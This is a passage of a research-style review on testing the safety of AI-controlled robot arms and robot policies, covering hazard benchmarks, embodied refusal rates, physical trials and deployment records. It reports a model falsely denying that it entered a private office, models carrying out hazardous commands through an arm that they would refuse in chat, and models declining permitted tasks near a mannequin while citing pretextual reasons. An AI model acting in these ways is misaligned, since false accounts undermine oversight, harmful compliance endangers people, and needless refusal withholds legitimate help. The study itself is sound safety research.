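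The best result was 56%, which GPT-5.5 achieved on the first question with extra external cameras. An expert who labelled the same clips reached 74%. Across models and camera set-ups, the models recognised 39% of collisions with the person and 21% of collisions with the surroundings. They also raised many false alarms. With ordinary colour images from the robot's arm and the person's head, GPT-5.5 predicted a collision in 77% of near misses. The expert, using all the cameras, did so in 22%.

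The models did badly partly because the images lacked the evidence they needed. The expert also did badly at spotting contact with the surroundings from the closer cameras, because none of them shows the robot's whole body and a light touch causes no visible change. Readings from the robot's joints might reveal such a touch, but the models didn't receive them. TouchSafeBench is therefore a fair test of a monitor that relies only on cameras, but it is harsh on robots that can also sense contact.

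Models newer than GPT-5.5 have not closed the gap in a related test from November 2026. *WAtcher* (2026) gives a model the camera views, the robot's state and the next second or so of planned movement, and tests whether the model can predict if the movement will cause a hazard. The best of ten general-purpose models reached 73% *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of hazards it caught and the share of safe movements it judged safe. When a knife and a hand were both in view, the models' answers depended more on the knife being there than on where the hand was. The best model reached 81% when given richer inputs and one worked example per category.

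A detector trained for the purpose did much better. It caught 94 of 100 hazards and raised 10 false alarms on 200 safe movements. That false alarm rate may still be too high. If it were the same for ordinary movements, a robot that checked every second would stop unnecessarily 180 times an hour. The rate in a home may be lower, since test cases tend to be harder than everyday movements.

### From a written hypothetical to a simulated robot

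In a December 2026 Anthropic study, Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave the Claude models the same six everyday situations in writing and in simulation, and the models behaved much worse in simulation. In one scene, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate is 22–40%, but it applies only to that scene.

They attribute much of the difference to models failing to understand their surroundings. A sentence such as "a toddler asks for the knife" names both the toddler and the knife, but a robot's model has to find the toddler in the images, identify the object in the gripper and connect the two while also working out how to move.

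In 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. Researchers should therefore count violations using the simulator's record or a camera, because the model's account of its actions can be false.

### HazardArena's paired scenes

When a robot doesn't complete a dangerous task, the result doesn't show whether the policy recognised the danger or lacked the skill. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs every dangerous scene with a harmless twin. The two scenes have the same layout, objects and required movement, and differ only in what the action means. For example, the robot puts a battery pack on a tray in the harmless scene and on a cooktop in the dangerous one. The benchmark has 40 tasks in seven categories, including fire, chemicals, privacy and food safety.

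The harmless twin shows what the robot is able to do. The success rates below are invented to show how to read a pair.

| Policy | Completes the harmless twin | Completes the dangerous twin | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 8% | Too unskilled to tell |
| B | 80% | 75% | Able, and ignores the danger |
| C | 80% | 5% | Able, and probably avoids the danger |

Judged on the dangerous scenes alone, A and C would look almost equally safe.

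HazardArena also records how far each rollout got. An *attempt* begins when the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object. A *commit* means the robot has reached a position from which it will complete the task if it continues. A robot that carries the battery pack to the cooktop and then drops it on the floor counts as a commit but not a success.

The researchers trained four policies, including π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, on 600 demonstrations of six harmless tasks, then tested an early and a late version of each policy. As the policies got better at the harmless tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous counterparts. A filter that checked the instruction and the scene before the robot reached the commit stage substantially reduced unsafe behaviour with little loss of performance.

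It is unsurprising that these policies never declined an instruction, since every demonstration they were trained on shows a robot following one. The more useful result is that their skill carried over to dangerous scenes without any caution. A weakness of the pairing is that a policy trained on trays might fail at the cooktop because the cooktop is unfamiliar, which would look like caution. Adding a second harmless twin with an equally unfamiliar target would help to rule this out.

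### RoboHarm

General-purpose language models are harder to excuse, because their developers do train them to refuse harmful requests. In September 2026, Robocurve, a company that builds open-source tools for testing robots, according to Y Combinator, tested this training on robot arms. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the set-up. Three policies each controlled a pair of robot arms and received five hazardous instructions, 20 times per instruction. The scenes involved a blade and a baby doll, a pressurised can and a burner, a metal tool and a toaster, a battery and water, and containers of household chemicals.

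GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are language models that sent commands to the arms. MolmoAct2 is a VLA and cannot refuse in words.

| Out of 100 trials | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused for safety reasons | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Attempted the task | 97 | 80 | – |
| Completed the task | 60 | 34 | 6 |

Fable 5.1 refused the task in the doll scene, the only one that looked like violence, in all 20 trials. It attempted every other task in every trial, including those where the danger came from pressure, electricity, a battery or chemicals. With the pressurised can, it succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 12 for GPT-6 Astra.

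MolmoAct2 refused no tasks, but it would look by far the safest in a table that listed only completions because it failed to complete 94. Fable 5.1 left 66 tasks unfinished, of which it refused 20 and attempted 46 unsuccessfully. For GPT-6 Astra, 37 of the 40 unfinished tasks were failed attempts. Policies that do nothing can also seem safe, but here the robot was often attempting the task.

Safety that comes from clumsiness is also temporary, because rob
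policies are becoming more reliable. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks robot policies across benchmarks and finds that the best policy completed 43% of tasks at least 80% of the time in November 2026, up from 25% three months earlier. If GPT-6 Astra's successors attempt the same tasks as often but fail at fewer of them, completions could rise from 60 towards 97 even if the models judge danger no differently.

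RoboHarm is a small experiment. Each instruction had a single wording, and some didn't mention the hazard, so different wording might have changed the number of refusals. Twenty repeats of one scene are also weak evidence about other scenes, so for any claim about hazards in general, the sample size is better counted as five scenes. The surviving records don't fully establish whether every appliance was switched on or what was in every container. The trials show what the policies attempted, but not how much damage would have followed.

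The toaster and battery trials are better evidence that a model failed to recognise a hazard than the doll trial, because they used the same objects that would be dangerous in a kitchen. A model that stabs a doll has harmed nobody and may have recognised it as a doll, which is a reasonable defence of a single trial.

### The same request in text and through an arm

In a follow-up study, *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models in such trials lacked information or failed to use it. They gave several models the same kinds of hazardous request as text and as instructions to a robot the models controlled. The models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked in text, and 84% when the text described a robot. Refusals fell to 25% when the models wrote code to control a simulated robot, and to 18–19% when they commanded the gripper or the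 joints directly. Every model refused less often when it controlled the robot.

When the models answered in text and were given a list of the objects on the table, they refused 51 of 70 requests for the burner and 53 of 70 for the toaster. When they had the same list and controlled the arm, they refused none. Poor visual recognition can't explain the difference in these cases, because the models had the objects' names both times.

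The researchers then ran 612 trials on a physical arm with six of the models. The models refused in 18% of trials, almost the same as the 19% in simulation, and each model's refusal rate was also similar in the two settings. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every request in text, but it and GPT-6 Sol refused in none of their 201 physical trials. Most refusals again came from the doll scene, where the models refused in 70 of 118 trials. In the other scenes they refused in only about 8%.

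A written test can understate a model's caution as well as overstate it, though overstatement was far more common. Both Claude models agreed to all of the doll requests when a user made them in text, yet models controlling a robot arm refused the doll request more than any other.

Together with Anthropic's study, this suggests two separate causes. Sometimes the model doesn't notice the toddler. At other times it has all the facts and would refuse the job in conversation, but treats it as a series of movements to get right. Better cameras might help with the first cause but wouldn't help with the second.

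### RoboRisk

Most dangerous moments in a home arise during acceptable requests, so refusing is the wrong response. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboRisk, a benchmark that includes such cases. It has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm, in five groups. Some instructions are dangerous, such as putting a phone in a bowl of water. Others are harmless, but the obvious way to follow them is dangerous, such as carrying a drink past a laptop. The other three groups involve a hand or pet that appears midway, a note in the scene that contains misleading instructions, and a danger the user mentioned earlier, such as an allergy.

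Each run ends in harm, safe success or "safe incomplete" (no harm, but the task wasn't finished). The table shows how often four models caused harm in simulation, with three runs per task.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instruction | 11% | 15% | 83% | 2% |
| Harmless instruction, dangerous route or method | 32% | 52% | 71% | 22% |
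| Danger that appears midway | 2% | 9% | 78% | 18% |
| Misleading text in the scene | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Danger mentioned earlier | 0% | 0% | 38% | 2% |
| All tasks | 11% | 18% | 61% | 9% |

Every model except GPT-6 Luna caused the most harm when the instruction was harmless but the direct route was dangerous. For example, a model has no reason to refuse "put the cup on the coaster", but it has to recognise that a laptop is between the cup and the coaster and go around it. Leading models often failed to do this.

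The "harm" label covers carrying a drink over a laptop without spilling any, and any attempt to grasp an object that is dangerous for the task, even if the robot then stops. An arm that strikes the table gets the same label as one about to hit a person. Zhu and colleagues chose a broad label because judging how close each run came to damage would be subjective. This makes the labels more consistent, but they don't record severity or safety margin.

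GPT-6 Astra's results in RoboRisk differ greatly from its results in RoboHarm. In RoboRisk, it caused harm in 10 of 87 simulated runs with dangerous instructions and in none of three runs on the physical arm. One of those three involved a battery pack and water, a combination that it completed in 14 of 20 RoboHarm trials. The software may explain some of the difference, because RoboRisk lets a model end a run with the status "refused", which could make refusal a normal way to finish. A refusal rate applies to a model together with its instructions and control software, so a buyer can't assume that the rate measured on one robot will hold on another.

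In the physical tests, each model attempted each task once. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra each caused harm in 2 of 13 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3, GPT-6.1 Sol in 5 and Grok 4.7 in 10. The 95% interval for 2 of 13 is about 4–42%, so these runs give little basis for ranking the first three models. The team left GPT-6 Luna out because it had moved the arm unpredictably in early tests.

RoboRisk also shows how scoring can fail to distinguish refusal from inaction. When an instruction is dangerous, any run without harm counts as a safe success, even if the robot did nothing. The Dream API, a commercial service that turns instructions into robot movements, caused no harm in 39 simulated runs and had 11 safe successes. Nine of these were for dangerous instructions, and it had none in three of the other four groups.

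### Caution in the wrong place

The models were sometimes too cautious when controlling the physical arm. One task required moving a blade past a mannequin's hand, and another required setting a knife down beside it. Four of the five models declined both tasks and never moved the arm, while Grok 4.7 attempted both and caused harm each time. GPT-6 Astra had safely completed simulated versions of these tasks in 30 of 36 runs.

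When Zhu and colleagues asked why, the models mentioned camera accuracy and calibration. But when they replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started at once with the same cameras. The team suspects the cause is built-in safety rules that apply whenever a person seems to be present. Medicine had a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each declined in all 15 of their simulated runs to put even a permitted first dose into a drink.

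GPT-6 Astra declined to carry a knife past a hand in one laboratory but stabbed a doll in another. The prompts and software differed, but neither response seems to be based on a careful estimate of how likely someone was to get hurt. A robot for an older person has to hand over scissors and bring the right pills, so one that declined all such jobs would be harmless but of little use.

Written safety rules may help reduce harm. The LEASH system gives the controlling model 13 rules and adds a second, faster model that approves or rejects the instruction, each action, and each opening or pour by the gripper. In simulation, the harm rate fell from 11% to zero for GPT-6 Astra, from 18% to 1% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 61% to 13% for GPT-6 Luna. Safe successes rose slightly for the first two and more than doubled for GPT-6 Luna. On the physical arm, four of the five models each caused no harm in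 13 runs, which is still compatible with a harm rate of up to 21%.

The rules probably explain much of this result, because the second model blocked only about half of the dangerous instructions, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol declined the rest themselves. Language models can apparently use a paragraph of warnings in a way that VLAs can't. When Luo and colleagues and Huang and colleagues gave VLAs safety instructions, the instructions mostly lowered the success rate.

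But the rules closely match the hazards in the test. One forbids carrying open drinks over things that must stay dry, which is the hazard in several tasks, and others cover allergies, doses and hot tools. It is unknown how much the rules would reduce harm from hazards they don't cover.

### Whether refusal belongs in a safety margin

There is a good case for counting refusal as part of a robot's safety margin. When a toddler asks a robot for a knife, the model's judgement may be the only thing that prevents an injury. If refusal were left out, a model that refuses such requests would have the same margin as one that complies.

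Refusal is a yes-or-no result, so it doesn't measure a safety margin, which is a distance from a limit. A force 42 newtons below the limit could rise by that much before something broke. But if a model refuses one wording of a request in all 20 trials, that doesn't show whether it would refuse another wording. Researchers could vary the phrasing and the objects and report how often the model still refuses, much as others move a camera until the policy fails. This would be useful, but differences in wording have no natural unit, so the result would still be a rate.

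Averaging refusals together with measured safety margins would also hide the worst cases. Suppose a robot refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests and, in the other five, brings a blade within a centimetre of someone's hand. If each refusal counts as a large margin, the average margin will be large despite the five near misses.

It therefore seems better to report refusals as a separate rate and to measure safety margins only in runs where the robot went ahead. The refusal rate on harmless versions of the same requests also needs to be reported, since otherwise a robot that refuses everything would get a perfect score. The timing of a refusal matters too, because a robot that refuses before moving leaves the room as it was, while one that stops halfway may be holding a hot pan over a child and still has to put it down somewhere safe.

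## Trials on physical robots and how well simulation predicts them

Physical trials include the friction, camera noise and motor delays that simulators only approximate. But no two trials are exactly the same, so careful evaluators spend much of their effort keeping the differences from favouring one policy over another.

### Fixed starts, blind evaluators and rubrics

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, is an unusually rigorous comparison of policies first trained on hundreds of tasks with policies trained on only one. It used 1,800 physical trials and more than 47,000 simulated rollouts. The physical tasks ranged from putting a kiwi in the centre of a table to coring an apple and slicing it with a knife.

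The team took the precautions that Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend. It ran the physical trials in bundles. In each bundle, every policy attempted the same starting arrangement once, and the order of the policies was random. An image overlay helped the evaluator restore the arrangement before each attempt, and the evaluator didn't know which policy was running. Each policy made 50 trials per task under each set of conditions, and the team used a sequential test to compare success rates.

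Evaluators also answered a rubric of yes/no questions, some about progress ("robot grasped the apple") and some about failures ("robot dropped apple"). The share of milestones reached gives a task completion score. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of those they rechecked. This level of disagreement hardly matters when policies succeed about half the time, as the team intended, but it would matter a great deal for a claim that a robot fails once in 1,000 attempts, because evaluators would disagree on about 23 trials for every real failure.

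The rubric can record a dropped apple, but the two main measures, success rate and task completion, don't include force, damage, near misses or emergency stops, even for the task with the knife.

After finishing the physical trials, the Toyota team found a coding error that had wrongly scaled some of the training data. Repeating the trials would have been too expensive, so the team measured the error's effect in simulation. The effect was small under normal conditions, but the corrected policy did better under changed conditions.

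### Letting evaluators choose the task

Fixed arrangements make trials comparable but limit them to a few scenes. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead lets evaluators at seven academic institutions choose their own scenes and tasks. A server assigns the evaluator two policies at random and hides their identities. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies from nearly the same starting state. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice in writing.

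A standard way to turn such choices into a ranking is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each policy an ability θ:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If policy A's ability is 1 higher than policy B's, A should win 73% of comparisons. The model assumes that conditions are the same in every comparison, but here they vary. For example, a task that is far too easy or too hard for both policies gives little evidence about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore add terms for the difficulty of a task and for how well each policy suits it, and estimate them from the same choices.

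To check the ranking from 612 paired comparisons, evaluators also ran the other five policies after each comparison, for a total of 4,284 trials. The ranking from paired comparisons matched the ranking from all the trials better than a conventional test with 17 tasks and 44 trials per policy did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

RoboArena has no separate score for force, damage, near misses or stops, so safety affects the results only if an evaluator considers it. Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but preferred one, for instance because it moved faster or more confidently. A faster arm may well be worse near a person, because it would hit harder.

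The trials also leave out some of the most dangerous policies. Before a new policy joins the pool, a trained evaluator tries it in a few scenes, ready to intervene. This protects the robots, but a policy that swings wildly will probably fail the check and never appear in the ranking. Publishing how many policies fail, and why, would provide safety data with little extra work.

### A best score of 12.8%

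*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) standardises the surroundings as well as the starting arrangement. Black curtains and fixed lamps surround the table, and rigid mounts hold the arms and main camera in place. Evaluators match each scene to a stored image, which takes 14 seconds on average for five objects. Three people then score each video independently without knowing which policy it shows.

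The physical part has 18 tasks, six for each of three two-armed robots. Ten policies attempted each task ten times. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 23 of 180 trials, or 12.8%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 9–18%. It stacked bowls in six of ten trials but never plugged in a charger. Experts controlling the same robots succeeded every time, so the tasks were possible, though each expert had more than 1,500 hours of practice.

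These results are from 3 July 2026 and may already be outdated. On RoboDojo's separate set of simulated tasks, the best success rate had risen from 8.8% to 14.9% by 4 August, according to *XPolicyLab* (2026).

A physical success rate depends heavily on the tasks. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), every policy succeeded in 70–95% of trials at moving a pen and in at most 10% at sorting objects by colour. The ranking of two policies can even reverse from one benchmark to another. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports a success rate of 33.6% for its own policy and 12.7% for π0.5 on RoboChallenge, another physical benchmark. On RoboDojo's physical tasks, StarVLA-α had a success rate of only 1.7%, far below that of π0.5. The two benchmarks use different tasks and training, so neither result shows which policy is better in general.

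Under RoboDojo's rules, the person in charge of a trial may stop the robot if it hits the table, the surrounding frame or itself. An emergency stop cuts off the policy and slowly returns the arm to its starting position. But the leaderboard lists only success rates and progress scores, so it doesn't show how often anyone had to intervene.

The policy DM0 scored zero on every physical task, as would a policy that never moved. But Chen and colleagues report that DM0 often moved so erratically that someone had to watch it closely or intervene. RoboDojo publishes its evaluation videos, so other researchers could count the stops and visible collisions, but they couldn't measure the forces.

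### Scoring how the robot moves

Some information about movement is available on almost any arm, because the joints report their own positions. Wagh and Rudrasamudram (2026), in *FRAME*, use these readings to work out the gripper's path and then measure its length, curvature and smoothness. With p_i as the gripper's position at step i, the smoothness score is:

average of |(p_{i+2} − p_{i+1}) − (p_{i+1} − p_i)|

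This score is the average change from one step's movement to the next, so a jerky path has a higher score. Recording the robot's position twice as often would cut the score to about a quarter for the same smooth movement, so scores from different robots are comparable only at the same recording rate.

The physical test used an SO-101 arm, which had to pick up an object and put it in a bin. Each policy made ten attempts.

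| Policy | Successes | Average path length | Smoothness score (lower is smoother) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 5 of 10 | 2.5 m | 0.59 |
| π0 | 0 of 10 | 2.9 m | 0.58 |

π0 moved as smoothly as SmolVLA but never completed the task. Wagh and Rudrasamudram suggest that it started the right movement and then missed the grasp. Smoothness therefore adds information that success rate leaves out, but it is a poor measure of safety. An arm can glide smoothly into someone's face.

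FRAME also defines three safety measures: collisions per time step, the closest distance to any obstacle, and a "risk factor", which is the average of 1 divided by the distance. The experiment reports none of them because the arm had no contact or proximity sensors. It also doesn't report force, damage or stops.

Like other averages, the risk factor can hide a near miss. Suppose one robot stays 50 centimetres from a person for 99 steps and is 1 centimetre away for one step. With distances in metres, its risk factor is 2.98. A second robot that stays 30 centimetres away throughout has a risk factor of 3.33, so it appears more dangerous. Comparing their closest distances, 1 centimetre and 30 centimetres, correctly ranks the first robot as more dangerous.

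### Why physical safety trials are difficult

RoboDojo's 180 trials with π0.5 took 202 minutes, or about 67 seconds each including resets. At that pace, the 3,000 failure-free trials needed to rule out a failure rate above 0.1% would take 56 hours. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 234 days of continuous testing.

Trials that cause damage take longer still. After a robot breaks a glass, someone has to sweep up and find an identical one. A bent gripper can affect every later trial. Even ordinary trials wear out equipment. RoboDojo uses a replaceable table cover partly because repeated trials damage the surface.

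Stopping a robot protects the equipment but hides how severe the failure would have been. If an evaluator stops an arm 10 centimetres from a shelf, the recording doesn't show whether the arm would have brushed the shelf or smashed it. Evaluators could record the arm's speed and distance from the obstacle at each stop, which would at least allow a rough estimate of the impact.

Measuring force directly depends on which sensors a robot has and where they are. A sensor in the wrist measures contact with the gripper and whatever it holds, but not a collision between the elbow and a cupboard. Torque sensors in the joints can detect contact along much of the arm, but software has to subtract the forces caused by the arm's own weight and movement. An error in that calculation can produce a false reading of light contact or hide a real one.

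The hardest limit on physical trials is ethical, because the most important failures are ones no volunteer should experience. Researchers can't test whether a robot notices a toddler by putting one at risk of being hit. In the pain experiments, volunteers faced a known device whose force rose gradually, and they could stop it themselves. A learned policy's next movement is much less predictable.

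### Stand-ins for people and fragile objects

A mannequin can take the person's place, as dolls and mannequin arms did in RoboHarm and RoboRisk. Trials with a mannequin show whether the robot goes near a body and what it does there, but not necessarily how badly a person would be hurt, because hard plastic responds to a blow differently from flesh.

Crash dummies and the spring-and-pad devices that engineers use to check factory arms measure contact force well, but a camera may not recognise a metal box with a pad on it as a person. Testing the full sequence, from detecting a person to touching them, requires a stand-in that looks like a person and gives way on contact as a human body would.

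Even a good dummy doesn't reach for the same cup as the robot or flinch when touched. A motor could move its arm on a fixed schedule, which would make trials repeatable but leave out how a person reacts to the robot. The policy may also behave differently if it distinguishes the dummy from a person.

Objects can carry sensors too. An accelerometer in a plastic cup, used in place of a wine glass, records how hard the robot puts it down or drops it. Force sensors under a shelf measure blows from above, and coloured cold water can show where boiling soup would have landed. With these substitutes, researchers can repeat a failure many times and measure its severity. But each substitute has to match the real object in the properties that affect the failure. A plastic cup with a sensor inside may be heavier and less slippery than a wine glass, which could change how often the robot drops it.

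The sensor must also take readings often enough to catch short impacts. A hard impact can last 5 milliseconds, and a sensor that takes a reading every 50 milliseconds would miss about nine in ten impacts of that length. At 1,000 readings a second, it would record about five readings during each one.

### How closely simulated and physical results agree

Ten policies completed both parts of RoboDojo. The table ranks some of them among those ten by average score.

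| Policy | Rank in simulation | Rank on physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| X-VLA | 2 | 5 |
| StarVLA-α | 4 | 8 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 8 | 2 |
| DM0 | 9 | 10 |

Across all ten, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.58. This is only a rough guide to how well simulation predicts reality, because the simulated and physical tasks differ. Chen and colleagues also trained each policy only once per physical robot, so luck in training could explain some of the changes in rank.

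The Toyota team ran some of the same tasks in simulation and on physical robots. They expected simulation to be easier, but two tasks went better on the physical robots. For one, turning a mug the right way up, the gap probably came from a difference in the rules rather than in physics. Simulated rollouts stopped at a fixed time limit, while evaluators let physical trials continue. When the team cut the physical recordings off at the same limit, the success rate fell to a similarly low level as in simulation. The better result on the other task, placing the kiwi, remained unexplained.

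### Correcting simulation with a few physical trials

Researchers can use an imperfect simulator if they measure its error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. They run many simulated tests, choose some of them at random and repeat those on a physical robot. The estimate of the robot's true average score is:

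estimate = average simulated score over all tests + average of (physical score − simulated score) over the repeated tests

Suppose a policy averages 60% over 760 simulated tests, and the researchers repeat 60 of those tests on the physical robot. On these 60 tests, the policy averages 58% in simulation and 48% on the robot. The correction is −10 percentage points, so the estimate of its average score on the physical robot is 50%.

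A confidence interval around this estimate remains valid even if the simulator is badly wrong, provided that the tests are a random sample of the conditions of interest. A poor simulator makes the interval wider, not misleading. Whether the method saves any trials depends on how much the correction varies from test to test:

variance of correction = σ_P² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Pσ_S

Here σ_P and σ_S are the standard deviations of the physical and simulated scores, and ρ is the correlation between them. If the two standard deviations are equal, the formula becomes 2(1 − ρ)σ_P². The correction then varies less than the physical scores only when ρ is above 0.5. Below that, the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the physical trials alone, even with unlimited simulation.

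Badithela and colleagues tested this with a Franka arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and added objects from an existing library for the extra simulations. They ran two policies, one trained only to put a tomato on a plate and the other a version of π0 trained to put seven objects in a box. Scores gave partial credit, for example for grasping an object without releasing it successfully.

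| Test | Correlation between simulated and physical scores | Variance of correction ÷ variance of physical scores, if both vary equally | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, five starting positions | 0.72 | 0.56 | About 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.82 | About 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 2.10 | None |

The last two rows involve the same robot, policy and simulator. The fourth starting position was harder both in simulation and on the physical robot, so the simulator correctly predicted lower scores there. After the researchers removed that position, the remaining differences were too subtle for the simulator to predict. A simulator can therefore identify hard conditions without predicting which attempts will fail under easier ones.

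Running more simulations can't remove this limit. In one check, the researchers increased the number of simulations to 50,000 by reusing objects, but the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000. Narrowing it further would require more physical trials or a better simulator.

The same formula works for violations, but the savings would probably be smaller, because simulated violation rates barely predicted physical ones in Peng and colleagues' trials. That comparison used average rates, not individual attempts, so the savings can't be calculated directly from it. Rare violations are even harder to estimate. If none occurs in 60 physical trials, the true rate could still be nearly 5%, and simulation can't rule out a kind of failure that its physics doesn't reproduce.

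### Why force is harder to simulate than success

A glass ends up in the same place whether the robot sets it down gently or hard, so a simulator can get the force wrong and still predict success correctly.

Contact is difficult to simulate because the equations change form whenever two objects touch or separate. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives the example of a rod sliding over rough ground, for which the equations of ideal rigid contact sometimes have no consistent solution and sometimes several. Physics engines find approximate solutions, often by letting the objects overlap slightly and pushing them apart. How far they overlap depends on how soft the programmer makes the contact.

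Softening a contact spreads the impact over more time and lowers the peak force. Suppose a 300-gram glass hits a fixed counter at 0.5 metres per second, and the simulator models the contact as an undamped spring of stiffness k. The peak force is then v√(mk), where m is the glass's mass and v its speed.

| Contact stiffness | Peak force | Greatest overlap | Duration of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 N/m | 9 N | 8.7 mm | 54 ms |
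| 10,000 N/m | 27 N | 2.7 mm | 17 ms |
| 100,000 N/m | 87 N | 0.9 mm | 5 ms |

The robot behaves identically in all three rows, but the highest force is ten times the lowest. A stiffer contact is usually more realistic for glass on stone, but it needs shorter time steps and more computation. Developers who mainly want to know whether the glass reaches the counter have good reason to choose a softer contact.

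Researchers could check for unrealistically soft contact by reporting how far simulated objects overlap during a rollout. But in research on robot hands, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found that papers report this overlap, if at all, for a planned grasp or movement, not for what the policy then does.

The Toyota and SureSim comparisons measured success or progress, so they don't show whether simulated forces were correct. Peng and colleagues compared violations, but a person judged the physical ones by eye. Kirschner and colleagues measured real forces but compared them with ISO's formula instead of a physics engine.

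There is better evidence that simulated damage scores can guide training. Balaji and colleagues used them to filter demonstrations, and the resulting policy was far safer on a physical arm. Filtering only requires the scores to rank gentle behaviour above rough behaviour, so the simulated forces don't have to be correct in newtons.

A fairly simple way to check simulated contact forces directly would be to drive an arm into a force-measuring device at several speeds, simulate the same contacts, and compare the peak force and duration. Without such a check, a simulated force limit is hard to interpret. In the spring model, making the contact four times as stiff doubles the peak force. A 150-newton blow would become a 300-newton blow and exceed SafeVLA-Bench's 200-newton limit, even though the robot had moved in the same way.

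## Interventions, breakdowns and injuries recorded in deployment

Over months of real work, a robot encounters conditions that nobody would think to stage in a laboratory. Researchers could use records of that work to answer many questions that trials leave open, but companies tend to publish a single percentage, if anything.

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of the available figures for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) put the reliability of robots that pick and unload goods in warehouses at over 99%, possibly 99.9%, after interviewing roboticists. Results were much lower for household tasks, where conditions change every day and the space isn't arranged around the robots as a warehouse can be. Physical Intelligence's robots folded T-shirts and shorts successfully 95% of the time and harder items such as jeans 75% of the time. They averaged about 52% on a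 set of demanding tasks that included turning a key in a lock.

### From a percentage to a shift

Suppose a warehouse arm attempts 600 picks an hour, or 4,800 in an eight-hour shift, and a person needs two minutes to resolve each failure.

| Success rate | Failures per shift | Average time between failures | Human time per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 240 | 2 minutes | 8 hours |
| 99% | 48 | 10 minutes | 96 minutes |
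| 99.9% | About 5 | 100 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99.99% | About 0.5 | 17 hours | 1 minute |

At 95% reliability, the arm would need a full-time helper. At 99%, one person could look after five arms, and at 99.9%, about fifty. The roboticists' range of "over 99%, possibly 99.9%" therefore covers a roughly tenfold difference in how much human help each arm would need.

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, give the similar example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day. If it gets 99% of them right, it still makes 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

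### Who counted, and what they counted

The table lists the main figures in Epoch AI's review that come from companies.

| Robot and task | Company's figure | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna, folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% success on more than 850 napkins | "Zero interventions" |
| Dyna, folding towels for ten commercial clients | 99% of more than 200,000 passed a quality check | Not stated |
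| Figure's humanoid, sorting parcels for an hour | 95% accuracy | Not stated |
| CATL's humanoids, plugging connectors into battery packs | 99% reliability | Not stated |
| Loki, cleaning offices and campuses for over six months | None | Remote control in "many edge cases" |

Dyna's 24-hour run is the most informative, because it gives the number of attempts, the duration and the amount of human help. With a 99.4% success rate, the robot failed on about five napkins without anyone intervening, so a run without interventions can still include failures. By the rule of three, one such run is compatible with an average of one intervention every eight hours. The towel figure implies about 2,000 rejected towels in three months, which would inconvenience a laundry but not injure anyone.

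An *intervention* is a person stepping in to correct, help or stop a robot. The review does not give any of these companies' definitions, which can greatly affect the reported rate. Suppose that during an eight-hour shift a remote operator takes control four times, and people on site clear two jams and press the emergency stop once. A company that counted only emergency stops would report one intervention in eight hours. If it counted all the help on site, it would report one every 2 hours 40 minutes, and if it also included remote control, one every 69 minutes.

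The review includes no intervention rate for warehouse arms or delivery robots. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows items, calls a person in the "rare cases" it can't handle. Wheeled delivery robots occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road.

Where companies publish no failure figures, Rivière and Denain sometimes infer high reliability from customers' continued use of the robots, as with hospital delivery robots and underwater vehicles. This is weak evidence, because a customer might keep a robot that needs rescuing every day if it still saves money. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando describes how the work of rescuing a robot can stay hidden, since a robot may have few collisions only because a trained engineer keeps restarting it or an operator rewrites its instructions after each misunderstanding. Ando proposes that every robot paper include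 a short card listing the intervention rate, the time under remote control and similar figures, with "not measured" as an acceptable entry.

### Injuries and deaths at work

Clearing a breakdown can be more dangerous than the breakdown itself, because it brings a person within the robot's reach. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths, 24 of them with maintenance on the robot noted in the records. The work was described in 17 of those, and in 12 of the 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. An arm that stops 48 times a shift therefore creates more chances for this kind of accident than one that stops five times, unless the person can clear the fault from outside its reach or always cuts the power first.

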